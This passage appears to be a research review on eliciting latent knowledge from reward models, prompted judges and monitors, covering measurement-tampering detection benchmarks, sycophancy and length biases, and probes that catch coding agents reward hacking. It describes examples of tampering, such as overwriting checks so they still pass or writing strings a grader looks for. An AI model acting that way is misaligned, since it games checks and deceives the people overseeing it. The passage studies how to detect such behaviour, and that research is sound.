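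Scoring new answers is harder. The designer in the programming example subtracted 3 points because they knew about the hole. To do the same, a reward model needs accurate information about the real features, including those that people miss, and getting that information out of a network is the ELK problem. Belief modelling uses both kinds of reporter. A human simulator supplies the features that raters believe an answer has while the developer fits the weights, and a direct translator supplies the real features when the model scores an answer. Belief modelling gives the developer a way to use a direct translator but doesn't provide one.

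Li and colleagues object that existing methods of this kind require someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for free-form language. The objection fits the worked examples, which use one probability to represent everything the rater is unsure of. Internal representations might remove the need for a hand-written list, but a developer would still have to show that those representations match what raters believed, especially for the answers that misled them.

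### Detecting tampering with several measurements

Another approach looks for signs of interference with the evidence instead of addressing the rater's beliefs. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduces four text datasets for this. Each example describes a situation and includes several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred.

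| Dataset | Measurements | What is actually true or false | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault: Python code in which a robber and a protector act on a list | Three printed checks, for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond" | A diamond object is still in the list | Code built from simple actions that can't fool the checks |
| Generated stories: an AI plans to reach a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions, according to GPT-4 | The money will be in the account, according to GPT-4 | Simply written stories from fewer kinds of prompt |
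| Text properties: a model rewrites a text according to conditional rules | Whether the new text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The last rule's condition holds | Texts whose other rules don't imitate the last one |
| Function correctness: a program with test cases | Whether each test passes | The program is correct | Functions of four lines or fewer |

The measurements always match the truth on the trusted examples but may not on the untrusted ones, for which the detector gets no true labels in training. An example in which every measurement is positive is a "real positive" if the outcome occurred and a "fake positive" if it didn't. For example, code can produce a fake positive by removing the diamond and then overwriting the vault's methods so that all three checks still pass. Roger and colleagues score a detector by how often it ranks a random real positive above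 a random fake one, which is an AUROC restricted to examples in which every measurement is positive.

The arrangement reproduces the choice between the two reporters. A detector trained only on trusted examples can learn either "the outcome occurred" or "all the measurements will be positive", since the two coincide there. To favour the truth, most of the methods start with a language model fine-tuned to predict the measurements and then use its activations:

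- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to tell untrusted examples whose measurements disagree from trusted ones. The hope is that whatever marks a half-successful attempt also marks a successful one.
- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fakes look stranger than real positives do.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the direction in the activations that encodes "all measurements positive", then trains a probe on the trusted examples with what remains.
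- *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole network but leaves out the overall verdict on untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive.

On the diamond dataset, with a 350-million-parameter code model, the probe for evidence of tampering reached an AUROC of 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The paper is inconsistent about how these results compare with those of a probe trained on the true labels, calling them close in one place and well short in another. The tampering probe's threshold, estimated without labels, was meant to let through 5 per cent of the fakes but let through 3.8 per cent.

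Results on the other datasets were less encouraging. On the stories, the tampering probe did best but was far from perfect, and a plain probe trained on the trusted set ranked fakes above real positives more than half the time. The tampering probe also beat the simple baselines on text properties. No method beat those baselines on function correctness, the dataset closest to a problem developers have today.

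Even the diamond result may depend little on the model understanding tampering. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the detectors did about as well, which suggests the model relied mostly on patterns in the generated data. Exclusion fine-tuning also worked about as well (0.90) without the step that was supposed to explain its success.

The most useful idea for reward modelling is that failed tampering leaves evidence. If an agent fakes one of two camera feeds, the feeds disagree. Detecting the disagreement requires more than one measurement, but a preference dataset usually has a single label for each comparison. A developer could add measurements by giving raters different views of the same answer: one reads the log, another reads the commands and a third runs the program. Comparisons on which the raters disagree would then serve as examples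 of partial tampering, and answers short enough to check completely as the trusted set.

Raters can disagree for reasons other than tampering, and Roger and colleagues suspect that their methods did badly on two datasets partly because inconsistent measurements there were weak evidence of tampering. Training would also give a policy an incentive to stop producing the half-successful tampering attempts that the probe learns from. The 2023 datasets were fixed, with no policy trying to evade detection, and Roger and colleagues recommended training such a policy next.

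Li and colleagues take that step on a related task. Their monitor is a language model that reads the agent's full trajectory and writes a critique, which a fixed verifier checks against the trajectory. The monitor scores +c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none and −c otherwise, and the agent loses reward in proportion to the monitor's score. Agent and monitor train together, so the monitor can adapt when the agent's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues prove that both are faithful at equilibrium under three conditions. The verifier's expected score must be less than c/2 away from the correct score for every trajectory and critique, so a low average error is not enough. The penalty must outweigh the agent's gain from deception, and some truly optimal policy must be honest.

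In tests with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, they report a 26 per cent improvement over the strongest baseline in reducing deception in role-play. Success without deception was 15.3 per cent higher than the strongest baseline's on a search task and 39.8 per cent higher on a shopping task. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger agent. These figures can't be compared with the 2023 AUROCs, because the monitor judges written trajectories instead of separating real from fake positives by their activations. The results suggest that seeing more of the evidence helps even against an agent that adapts, but they don't show whether giving the monitor activations as well would help further.

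### What a reward model's activations could add

A reward model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it reads. In the CUDA example, a reward model that reads the same log as the rater receives identical text after a hidden failure and after a decision to stop. Its activations are therefore identical too, and no probe can tell the two cases apart, however capable the backbone is.

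If the reward model also reads the commands, its input is enough to determine whether the installation failed. A successful installation would have appeared in the log, so a redirected error stream followed by no output means that the installation failed. A backbone pretrained on code may well represent this. Training still doesn't encourage the reward head to use that information, because the raters saw only the log and the best-fitting score is the same for both cases. A probe for failed installations could then reach an AUROC near 1 while the reward score stays at 0.5. The test is easy to run because a developer can generate the trajectories and knows which installations failed. It only requires giving the reward model more of the record than the raters saw.

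When raters and the reward model receive the same text, the reward model's activations can help only where raters overlooked or misunderstood something in it, such as a discarded error message in the middle of a thousand-line log. Roger and colleagues concede that completely successful tampering would leave no trace in the measurements. A reward model that reads only those measurements could not detect it.

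Some evidence doesn't exist yet when the rater judges. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observation from misprediction, in which a user approves of advice and only later suffers its consequences. A reward model's backbone might predict bad consequences better than the user does if the advice contains signs of them. Otherwise the information has to come from a later measurement, such as asking users again after they have acted on the advice.

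## What scalar reward models compute and what they score

A reward head could leave out knowledge that the backbone's activations contain, or give it so little weight that other information determines the score. Researchers have looked for this in real models mainly by altering the text or the activations and recording how the score changes.

### The reward head as a single direction

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for inspecting reward models, whose tools all start from the formula for a linear reward head. If h is the list of activations at the answer's last token, w the head's weights and b a constant, the score is

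r = w · h + b

The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activation h lies along it. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of Nadaf's two test models, h has 4,096 components. Two answers whose activations differ only at right angles to w get the same score, which leaves 4,095 dimensions for information that the score doesn't reflect. A correctness probe can use any direction, so if its direction is at right angles to w, the probe could be perfect while the score is at chance. More often, w probably overlaps partly with the correctness direction and also reflects length, tone or agreement with the user.

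The formula also lets Nadaf divide a score among the parts of the network. Each layer adds two outputs to a running total, one from an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and one from an MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. Because h is the sum of these outputs and the initial embedding, the score splits into one term for each, or 65 terms plus the constant for a 32-layer model. Nadaf treats a final normalisation step as part of w. The library can also apply w to the running total after each layer, to show where the scores of a preferred and a rejected answer begin to differ.

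On about 695 preference pairs, the Skywork model's gap between the two responses reached half its final size roughly 90 per cent of the way through the network. This held for pairs about helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The last MLP sublayer was among the ten largest contributors in nearly every pair.

The model may still work out correctness before its last few layers. Reading an early layer along w assumes that the layer encodes information in the same directions as the last one, but a fact could be encoded in a different direction until a late layer moves it onto w. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained new linear reward heads on various layers of frozen vision-language models, and the last layer was never the best. In one 4-billion-parameter model, a head on an intermediate layer scored 5.8 percentage points higher than one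 on the last layer.

A sublayer that contributes a lot to the score isn't necessarily causally important either. Nadaf copied each sublayer's activations from one answer of a pair into the other and measured the change in score. For a helpfulness pair, the last three MLP sublayers contributed most to the score, but copying their activations had almost no effect. Copying the first MLP sublayer's activations had by far the largest effect, presumably because every later layer depends on them. Across sublayers, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for the second model, ArmoRM. Nadaf ran this comparison on only one pair per category, so the averages are rough, but they are reason enough not to assume that an attribution chart shows where a model stores its knowledge.

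Nadaf also compared w with directions for particular concepts, each derived from contrasting answers. In the Skywork model, the cosine between w and the direction for agreement was 0.34, slightly higher than for verbosity (0.32) or helpfulness (0.29). Adding a concept's direction to the activations raised the score linearly, with a slope about 2.9 times the cosine for all six concepts. A linear head would produce that pattern by itself, so this experiment adds little to the cosine comparison.

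### Correct answers that lose on length or tone

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for biases and then tried to remove those biases. Three of the models are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller type of network.

To find the direction of a bias, Fein and colleagues average the final activations of answers that have some feature, subtract the average for answers that lack it, and scale the result to length one. They then remove that direction, p, from every activation before the head reads it:

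h_new = h − (p · h) p

With a linear head, projecting p out of h gives the same scores as keeping h and replacing w with w − (w · p) p. The corrected score is therefore another linear readout of the same activations. If it ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than the original score did, the activations held information about correctness that the original score did not reflect.

For the length test, the researchers used grade-school math problems, each with a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a wordier version of the correct one of about 477. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

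| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution, length direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |

The AllenAI model loses 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution gets longer, and removing one direction restores 19 of them. Its accuracy on the short solutions barely changes (81.9 per cent), so the correction doesn't work just by favouring long text. Some linear readout of the model's activations therefore beats its score by at least 19 points on the long solutions. This is the clearest sign among these studies that a scalar reward model has information its score leaves out.

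DeBERTa, by contrast, appears to do best on the long solutions, but its accuracy is at chance when the lengths match or the length direction is removed. It had been choosing the longer text, and these results give no evidence that it could tell which solution was right.

The AllenAI gap has a different cause from the gap in the worked example, where raters couldn't see the errors. Fein and colleagues attribute it to developers overcorrecting when they curated training data to stop models from rewarding length. The gap also shrinks on ordinary answers. When each model chose the best of 64 sampled solutions to new problems, removing the length direction raised average accuracy only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, and nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa. In the four newer models, score and length were almost uncorrelated among solutions to the same problem. Deliberately lengthened answers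 expose a weakness that sampled answers rarely trigger, although a policy in training might learn to exploit it by writing shorter answers.

Hedging had a similar effect. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, because a flatly stated wrong answer then often scored higher. Removing the hedging direction cut this drop for Skywork-Llama-8B from 27.1 points to 0.8. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, this model had almost always scored the correct answer higher without the hedge, whether or not it ranked that question's answers correctly. Afterwards, it scored the unhedged version higher for 65 per cent of the questions it ranked correctly and 34 per cent of those it got wrong, a difference that the general penalty for hedging had hidden. The model's scores also determine which questions count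 as ranked correctly, so the result doesn't show any knowledge beyond what the scores already expressed.

A direction can carry useful information as well as bias. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether the level a model preferred correlated with its accuracy. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, where half-strength removal left it roughly unchanged.

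All five models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list. Removing this bias reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions on multiple-choice mathematics from 27.7 points to 4.3, but left Skywork-Llama-8B's at about 7.7. Removing the position, length and hedging biases together, along with the confidence directions, reduced general accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1 to 69.3 per cent on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

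### Agreement with a mistaken user

Two biases resisted this treatment. In the weaker one, scores rose or fell slightly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in absolute terms but reached 0.37 for one pairing of reward model and writing style. Fein and colleagues argue that one direction can't capture this bias because the style signal is mixed with content and varies with the prompt.

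The other, sycophancy, is closer to the ELK problem. The researchers kept only questions for which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct option, then added a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer. With that sentence added, the models favoured the user's answer 24 to 63 per cent of the time. They had scored the correct option highest without it, which could be taken to mean that they knew the answer and scored otherwise.

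Deference does not explain all of these reversals. DeBERTa and Skywork-Llama-8B chose the correct answer every time without a suggestion, but when the user suggested that answer, DeBERTa chose it only 60 per cent of the time and Skywork-Llama-8B 89 per cent. Adding any suggestion, even a correct one, therefore changes some rankings. Sycophancy explains the AllenAI model's results much better, since its choice matched the user's suggestion 99.6 per cent of the time when the user was right and 58 per cent when the user was wrong.

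Removing the agreement direction didn't reliably recover the right answers. On MMLU it cut the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 50 to 36 per cent, but it also cut the benefit of correct suggestions on questions the model had got wrong, from 83 to 37 per cent. On multiple-choice mathematics, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76 to 89 per cent.

An appendix result suggests why. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's final activations to distinguish answers that agree with a user's wrong claim from answers that agree with a right one. The classifier is in effect a correctness probe for answers that agree with the user.

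| Reward model | AUROC, agreement with wrong against right claims | Agreement with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.77 | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.61 | 31% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.61 | 58% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.57 | 43% |
| DeBERTa | 0.49 | 63% |

In four of the five models the classifier was at chance or slightly above, and the model with the best separation was also the least sycophantic. If a model knew the answer and its head merely gave too much weight to agreement, the classifier should have done well on the more sycophantic models too. The results fit better with the explanation that the final activations no longer clearly mark the answer as wrong once the user has endorsed it. However, five models are too few to establish a relationship, and the classifier read only the last layer. It may also have pooled answers to different questions, which can hide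 a difference within each question.

### Mathematics models trained on correct labels

Training a reward model on correctness gives it no incentive to leave information about correctness out of its scores, so its mistakes are more likely to come from lacking that information. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied four such models for mathematics, two Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and two Llama models with 8 billion parameters each. One of the Llama models scores whole solutions. The other three models score each step, and the researchers used the score at the final step.

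They removed the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. In other tests they paired the solution with a different question or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. They compared scores using the smallest Skywork model and 32 solutions per question. Removing the question changed the score least, and among the removals, keeping only the final answer changed it most. Replacing the numbers changed the score more than removing or swapping the question did. Removing the question also changed the model's ranking of the solutions less than removing the early steps did.

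The researchers then had the reward models pick the best of several solutions from a separate language model. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| What the reward model read | Skywork 7B, best of 16 | Llama whole-solution model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 67.4% | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 67.2% | 32.2% |
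| Second half of the solution removed | 64.5% | 32.6% |
| Solution with another question | 64.7% | 24.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward models assess whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem. The Skywork column supports this, since that model keeps nearly all of its benefit without seeing the question. The Llama results support it less well, because that model loses 3.0 of the 10.4 points it had added. Many solutions also restate the problem, so a reader can often catch an algebra error without seeing the question.

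The swapped questions are weak evidence that the models ignore the problem. None of the candidate solutions answers the new question, so even a careful grader would have no good basis for choosing among them. The smallest Skywork model also responds strongly to altered numbers, which shows that it compares the question with the solution when it has both.

Still, the training loss rewards a model for estimating the probability that a solution is correct, so training pushes the head to use whatever the backbone computes about correctness. If the score follows coherence instead, the most likely reason is that these fairly small models could detect little else. But if every solution in the training data came with its own question, training never required the head to check whether the two matched, and the head might ignore a mismatch that the backbone represents. Xu and colleagues didn't probe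 the activations, so their results can't show whether this happened.

### Does preference training preserve correctness?

A backbone may lose its knowledge of correctness when developers fine-tune it on ratings, as an earlier section suggested. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, offer some evidence against a general loss. They froze a range of reward models, along with ordinary language models for comparison, and trained a linear classifier on each model's final activations to predict whether an answer was correct. The classifier reached 74.5 per cent on a reward model built from Mistral-7B and 62.5 per cent on Mistral-7B-Instruct. It reached 72.6 and 70.3 per cent on two reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B, against 69.4 on the instruction-tuned Llama.

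The "correct" labels are human ratings, so these figures are not evidence of knowledge that the raters lacked. A model that encoded only what raters believe would do just as well. Some of the accuracy may also come from an uneven split of labels. On the complexity task, the classifiers for five different reward models all scored exactly 90.9 per cent, which would happen if each always gave the most common label. The classifiers for two very different reward models likewise both scored 74.5 per cent on correctness.

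A few reward models have several heads, which might seem to make knowledge of correctness easier to find. ArmoRM, Nadaf's second test model, has 19, with labels such as "helpfulness", "safety" and "correctness". Another network uses the prompt to set each head's weight in the final score.

An unreviewed 2026 forum post reports tests of whether each head ranks pairs of answers as people did. By its count, 17 heads passed on a benchmark with pairs built to test specific abilities, and 18 passed on a dataset with separate ratings for each quality. Only one passed on 800 ordinary preference pairs, where several qualities vary at once. The verbosity head was 39 per cent accurate on the ordinary pairs and 95 per cent accurate on pairs that differed mainly in verbosity. The correctness head's accuracy rose much less, from about 45 to 65 per cent.

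The post needs independent checking. The forum's automated filter rejected it under a rule against text written with language models. Its count of 18 is also inconsistent with its own passing mark of 65 per cent, because four of the five heads with published accuracies on that dataset score below that mark. If the general pattern holds, a head can carry information about a quality and still look useless on data where other qualities also vary. A gap measured on a single dataset could therefore mislead in either direction.

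### The direct test and how to run it

None of these studies compares a correctness probe on a preference-trained reward model with the model's own score on the same pairs, separating answers that raters could have checked from those they could not. A limited search found no published study that does. The length experiment comes closest, but a patient rater could solve the problems it uses.

The test would need pairs of answers to the same prompt, one right and one wrong, with correctness established independently of the raters. Each answer should have a plain and a polished version, so that style doesn't reveal which answer is right. New raters would then judge the pairs with the same time limits and tools as the original raters. Pairs on which nearly all raters pick the right answer form the checkable group, and pairs on which they do no better than chance form the uncheckable group.

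The probe and the score then rank the same pairs, on prompts held out of the probe's training data. The probe-score gap is the difference between their accuracies. If a group had 1,000 pairs and the probe and score ranked a fifth of them differently, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.4 percentage points, small enough to detect a gap of five points.

The probe should also be trained on the backbone as it was before reward training. The results on uncheckable pairs would then distinguish four cases.

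| Probe on the original backbone | Probe on the reward model | Reward score | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Near chance or below | The model has the information and its score leaves it out |
| Accurate | Near chance | Near chance or below | Reward training lost the information or made it harder to read |
| Near chance | Near chance | Near chance or below | The model never had the information |
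| Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | The score uses the information even where raters couldn't check |

The last outcome is possible because a head that learns to reward correctness on checkable pairs might also reward it on other pairs. That would help developers and would count against the prediction that errors occur where raters fail to notice mistakes.

A probe trained on pairs like the test pairs has an advantage over a head trained on general chat data, regardless of the information each captures. To compare the probe with the score fairly, the researcher should fit a second linear head to the raters' choices on the probe's own training pairs, and count only the probe's lead over that head as the effect of the probe's labels. Villuri and colleagues found that the size of a gap depends heavily on the readout chosen for comparison.

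Evaluation errors can be much larger than the effect being measured. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) originally reported 95.2 per cent accuracy for a probe that predicts which of two replies a person preferred. A corrected evaluation did not reproduce that figure, and a linear probe reached 61.5 per cent. Researchers should also test probes on several layers, because the last may not be the best, and choose the layer using separate data.

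*Masked by Consensus* (2026) suggests another control, a probe on a different model's activations for the same material. Its probes predicted whether a language model's answers were correct, using either that model's activations or another's. A model's own activations could do better on a random sample of questions simply because its representations are better in general. On questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual knowledge and none for mathematics. If a probe on a small text encoder did as well as one on a reward model, the reward model probe would probably be relying on clues in the wording.

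Another version of the experiment, directly relevant to ELK, would train the probe only on checkable pairs and test it on the uncheckable ones. This would show whether a developer without correct labels for the uncheckable pairs could still extract the information. The probe might fail on those pairs by becoming a human simulator.

Developers seldom publish what each rater saw, so the most practical first experiment would use simulated raters. A researcher could take an open 8-billion-parameter model, vary how often the simulated raters check answers on each topic, generate the preference labels, and train a reward model on them. This would test whether ordinary reward training produces the predicted gap when raters' errors depend on the topic. It would not show how often real raters' errors follow such a regular pattern.

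## Judges and monitors whose verdicts leave out what they register

Researchers have compared probes with outputs more directly in another kind of evaluator, the prompted judge. A judge is an ordinary language model with no trained reward head that reads two answers and writes which one is better. A monitor similarly reads a record of an AI agent's work and reports whether the agent misbehaved.

### Two prompts that differ in one token

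Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, show a model two items, such as two summaries of a news article, and ask which is more coherent. They then write the verdict themselves in two versions, one choosing Choice 1 and the other Choice 2, which differ only in their last token. They record the last layer's activations at that token, φ₁ for Choice 1 and φ₂ for Choice 2.

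Both activations contain the same information about the article and the summaries, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The difference would still reflect the trivial fact that one text ends in "1" and the other in "2". To remove this, the researchers subtract the dataset's average φ₁ from each φ₁, and do the same with φ₂, before taking the difference. They assume that the most prominent thing left is whether the stated verdict agrees with what the model knows.

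A supervised probe learns weights w from labelled pairs:

P(Choice 1 is better) = σ(w · (φ₁ − φ₂))

An unsupervised probe needs no labels for training. It finds the direction along which the differences vary most, their first principal component, and classifies each pair by the side it falls on. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so someone must still decide which side means "Choice 1", but a few labelled examples would be enough for that.

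The study tested models from four families (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral), with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. Three of its six main datasets contain human ratings of text quality (NEWSROOM and SummEval for summaries, HANNA for short stories). The other three, ROCStories, MCTACO and CaTeRS, test common sense, for instance by asking which ending fits a story. To get a model's prompted verdict, the researchers compared its probabilities for "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the items to reduce position bias.

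The unsupervised probes matched the labels better than the prompted verdicts did in all but one test case, which involved the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. A small model's probe almost always beat the prompted verdict of a much larger model from the same family. Supervised probes trained on 5,000 examples did better still. On a separate set of chatbot answers, both kinds of probe reached an F1 score of about 0.8 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). When Llama 3.1 70B was tested on pairs designed to mislead evaluators, every method did worse, but performance fell less for the probes than for prompting on all but one subset.

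On the text-quality datasets, a probe that matches the labels better is better at predicting what raters think, so in ELK terms it could be a good human simulator. Answers to the common-sense questions depend less on taste, so those questions come closer to testing knowledge, although any reader could check the answers.

The supervised probe is also closely related to a reward model. If each activation's score is w · φ, the formula above is the Bradley–Terry formula, and the probe is a linear reward head on a frozen backbone. On the text-quality datasets, the study therefore found that a small reward head predicts raters' judgments better than prompting the same model does. This is not a case of a reward head failing to use what its backbone represents.

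### Translating activations into text

The second study adds a way to read activations without choosing a property in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a device developed at the AI company Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in the place where a word would normally enter the network, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to reproduce h. Training minimises the average of

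‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. Anthropic's autoencoders recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require z to be readable or true. The descriptions are readable mainly because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbalizer on summaries written by another model. They found that the descriptions capture themes more reliably than details. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. The researchers place more trust in claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

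*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) traces the problem to the training measure, which compares vectors rather than claims. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured the consequences for one released autoencoder. Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true, changed a single claim in each, such as "trademark" to "copyright", and checked which version the reconstructor mapped closer to the original activation. The original description was closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but closer than its own altered version only 60.2 per cent of the time (standard error 6.7 points, chance 50 per cent). A description can therefore identify its activation and still be a poor guide to whether any one of its claims is true.

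### Monitoring agents that cheat

A forum research report from July 2026 applied this device to monitors that look for reward hacking, in which a coding agent makes an automatic check pass without doing the task. For instance, an agent sometimes writes a file that contains the two strings the check looks for. The monitors were three open models, Qwen-7B, Gemma-12B and Gemma-27B, which read transcripts of stronger agents and judged whether the agent had reward hacked. The transcripts came from TRACE, MALT and Terminal-Wrench. Terminal-Wrench has three versions: the original, one with incriminating statements rewritten, and one with only the agent's commands and their outputs.

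The study compared four sources of evidence from the same monitors.

| Source | What it contains | How it yields a classification |
|---|---|---|
| Stated verdict | The monitor's probability of answering "YES" | Directly |
| Written reasoning | The monitor's chain of thought | A classifier trained on word counts |
| Activation probe | Activations at the monitor's answer to a follow-up question | A classifier trained on the activations |
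| Autoencoder text | Descriptions of the monitor's activations | A classifier trained on word counts, or a small language model without training |

The researchers first took autoencoder descriptions at eight evenly spaced positions in each transcript. The trained reader of these descriptions beat the stated verdict on MALT but not on the other collections, and an untrained reader with half a billion parameters was at or near chance on all of them. Most descriptions were about the text near the sampled position. On one task, the descriptions from a cheating run and an honest run both covered command-line output and formatting and hardly mentioned cheating.

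The results improved when the researchers asked the monitor a follow-up question, such as whether the agent had reward-hacked, and described the activation at its yes-or-no answer. The trained reader then beat the stated verdict on every dataset except the original Terminal-Wrench transcripts, though another passage of the report more cautiously describes the two as comparable on Terminal-Wrench as a whole. The activation probe did best overall, though written reasoning beat it on the original Terminal-Wrench transcripts. Written reasoning also recovered more of the missed cases than the autoencoder text did, but the autoencoder caught some that the reasoning missed.

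Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a follow-up question like this one lets a model draw new inferences from the whole context. The monitor may therefore have worked out only when asked that the agent had cheated, and then given a verdict that didn't fully reflect this. Only MALT provides evidence that a monitor registered the cheating while it was still reading.

The success of written reasoning also narrows the claim about latent knowledge. Information that the monitor writes down when allowed to reason is not latent in the sense used here, because an output expresses it. A one-word verdict leaves out most of that information. A developer who wants a better monitor should probably let it reason before trying to read its activations.

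### Did the judge know, or did the probe work it out?

A probe that detects cheating doesn't prove that the monitor had concluded the agent cheated. Suppose the activations separately encode E, which is 1 if the agent edited the tests, and P, which is 1 if the user permitted it. The agent cheated only if E is 1 and P is 0, the only case in which E − P exceeds 0.5. A linear probe trained on labelled examples can learn this rule even if the monitor never combined the two facts. The probe would do well on new transcripts too, so testing on held-out data rules out memorisation but not this explanation.

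The distinction matters for ELK because a probe that learned from labels what counts as cheating may be unable to detect kinds of cheating that people cannot spot. It may not matter to a developer who has labels, because the classifier works either way.

The two studies used several of the controls that address this objection.

| Control | Contrast-pair study | Monitor study |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe without labels | Yes, and it beat prompting | No |
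| Give the same labels to the model's own output | Yes, by fine-tuning the Gemma 2 models | For written reasoning, but not for the stated verdict |
| Test the probe on a different dataset | Yes, with mixed results for supervised probes | No |
| Train a classifier on the original text alone | No | No |
| Remove the probe's direction and see whether the verdict changes | Yes, with almost no effect | No |

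The unsupervised probes are the best answer to the objection, since they were trained without labels. Supervised probes beat Gemma 2 models fine-tuned on the same number of examples, so the labels alone don't explain the probes' advantage. However, Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake the probes with enough data, so part of the advantage may be that a probe has far fewer parameters to fit.

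The transfer tests suggest that each supervised probe partly learned what was particular to its own labels. Supervised probes trained on SummEval scored 0.78 on ROCStories, while an unsupervised probe trained on SummEval scored 0.99. The unsupervised directions from different datasets were mostly similar apart from their sign, but the supervised ones were nearly at right angles to one another.

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the models used the probes' directions by removing each direction from the last token's activations at every layer while the model gave its verdict. The F1 score changed by no more than 0.03. They treat this as evidence against the idea that the probes found features the models use in judging, though they also suggest that several other directions may carry the same information. Another possible explanation is that the probe reads a token that states a verdict, so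 it may detect the model's reaction to a finished answer rather than the process of choosing one.

Another reason this null result is hard to interpret is that removing information a verdict leaves out shouldn't change the verdict. We would therefore expect the same result whether the model had knowledge it didn't use or the probe's answer came from unrelated features.

In the monitor study, the probe and the trained readers had labels and the stated verdict did not, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the method. The most useful missing control is a classifier trained on word counts from the transcripts, which might detect cheating from characteristic commands without any monitor.

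As with the reward model that reads only the log, a monitor's activations can't add evidence about the agent that the transcript lacks. Denamganaï's framework therefore implies that an ideal reader of the transcript would gain nothing from them, though a real reader might. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on identifying traits such as a blog author's age group or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few activations than when it read the document. The autoencoder was trained without trait labels, but the verbalizer may still have contributed to the gain, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could infer more than the activation encodes.

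Reading a model's activations can also outperform asking it simply because the prompt was poor. *Pando* (2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. To control for it, *Pando* plants a known decision rule in a model, then trains some versions to explain the rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. If a truthful explanation works as well as reading the activations, the activations offered no special access. The monitor study partially checks for this by comparing activations with written reasoning, and their apparent advantage is much smaller in that comparison than in the one with the verdict.

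*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tested 64 open models and found that a small probe clearly beat the models' verdicts on adversarial pairs, even after controls for surface features and model family. The probe's advantage largely disappeared on tasks where judges follow a rubric and surface features are less misleading. The study leaves open whether the judges used the information that the probe recovered.

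### How a prompted judge differs from a reward head

The wording of the prompt, the order of the answers and the amount of reasoning allowed can all change a prompted judge's verdict. Maiya and colleagues expect the gap between what a judge registers and what its verdict reflects to narrow as models become better at following instructions. A reward head has no prompt to improve, and a more capable backbone may only help it reproduce the raters' mistakes more exactly.

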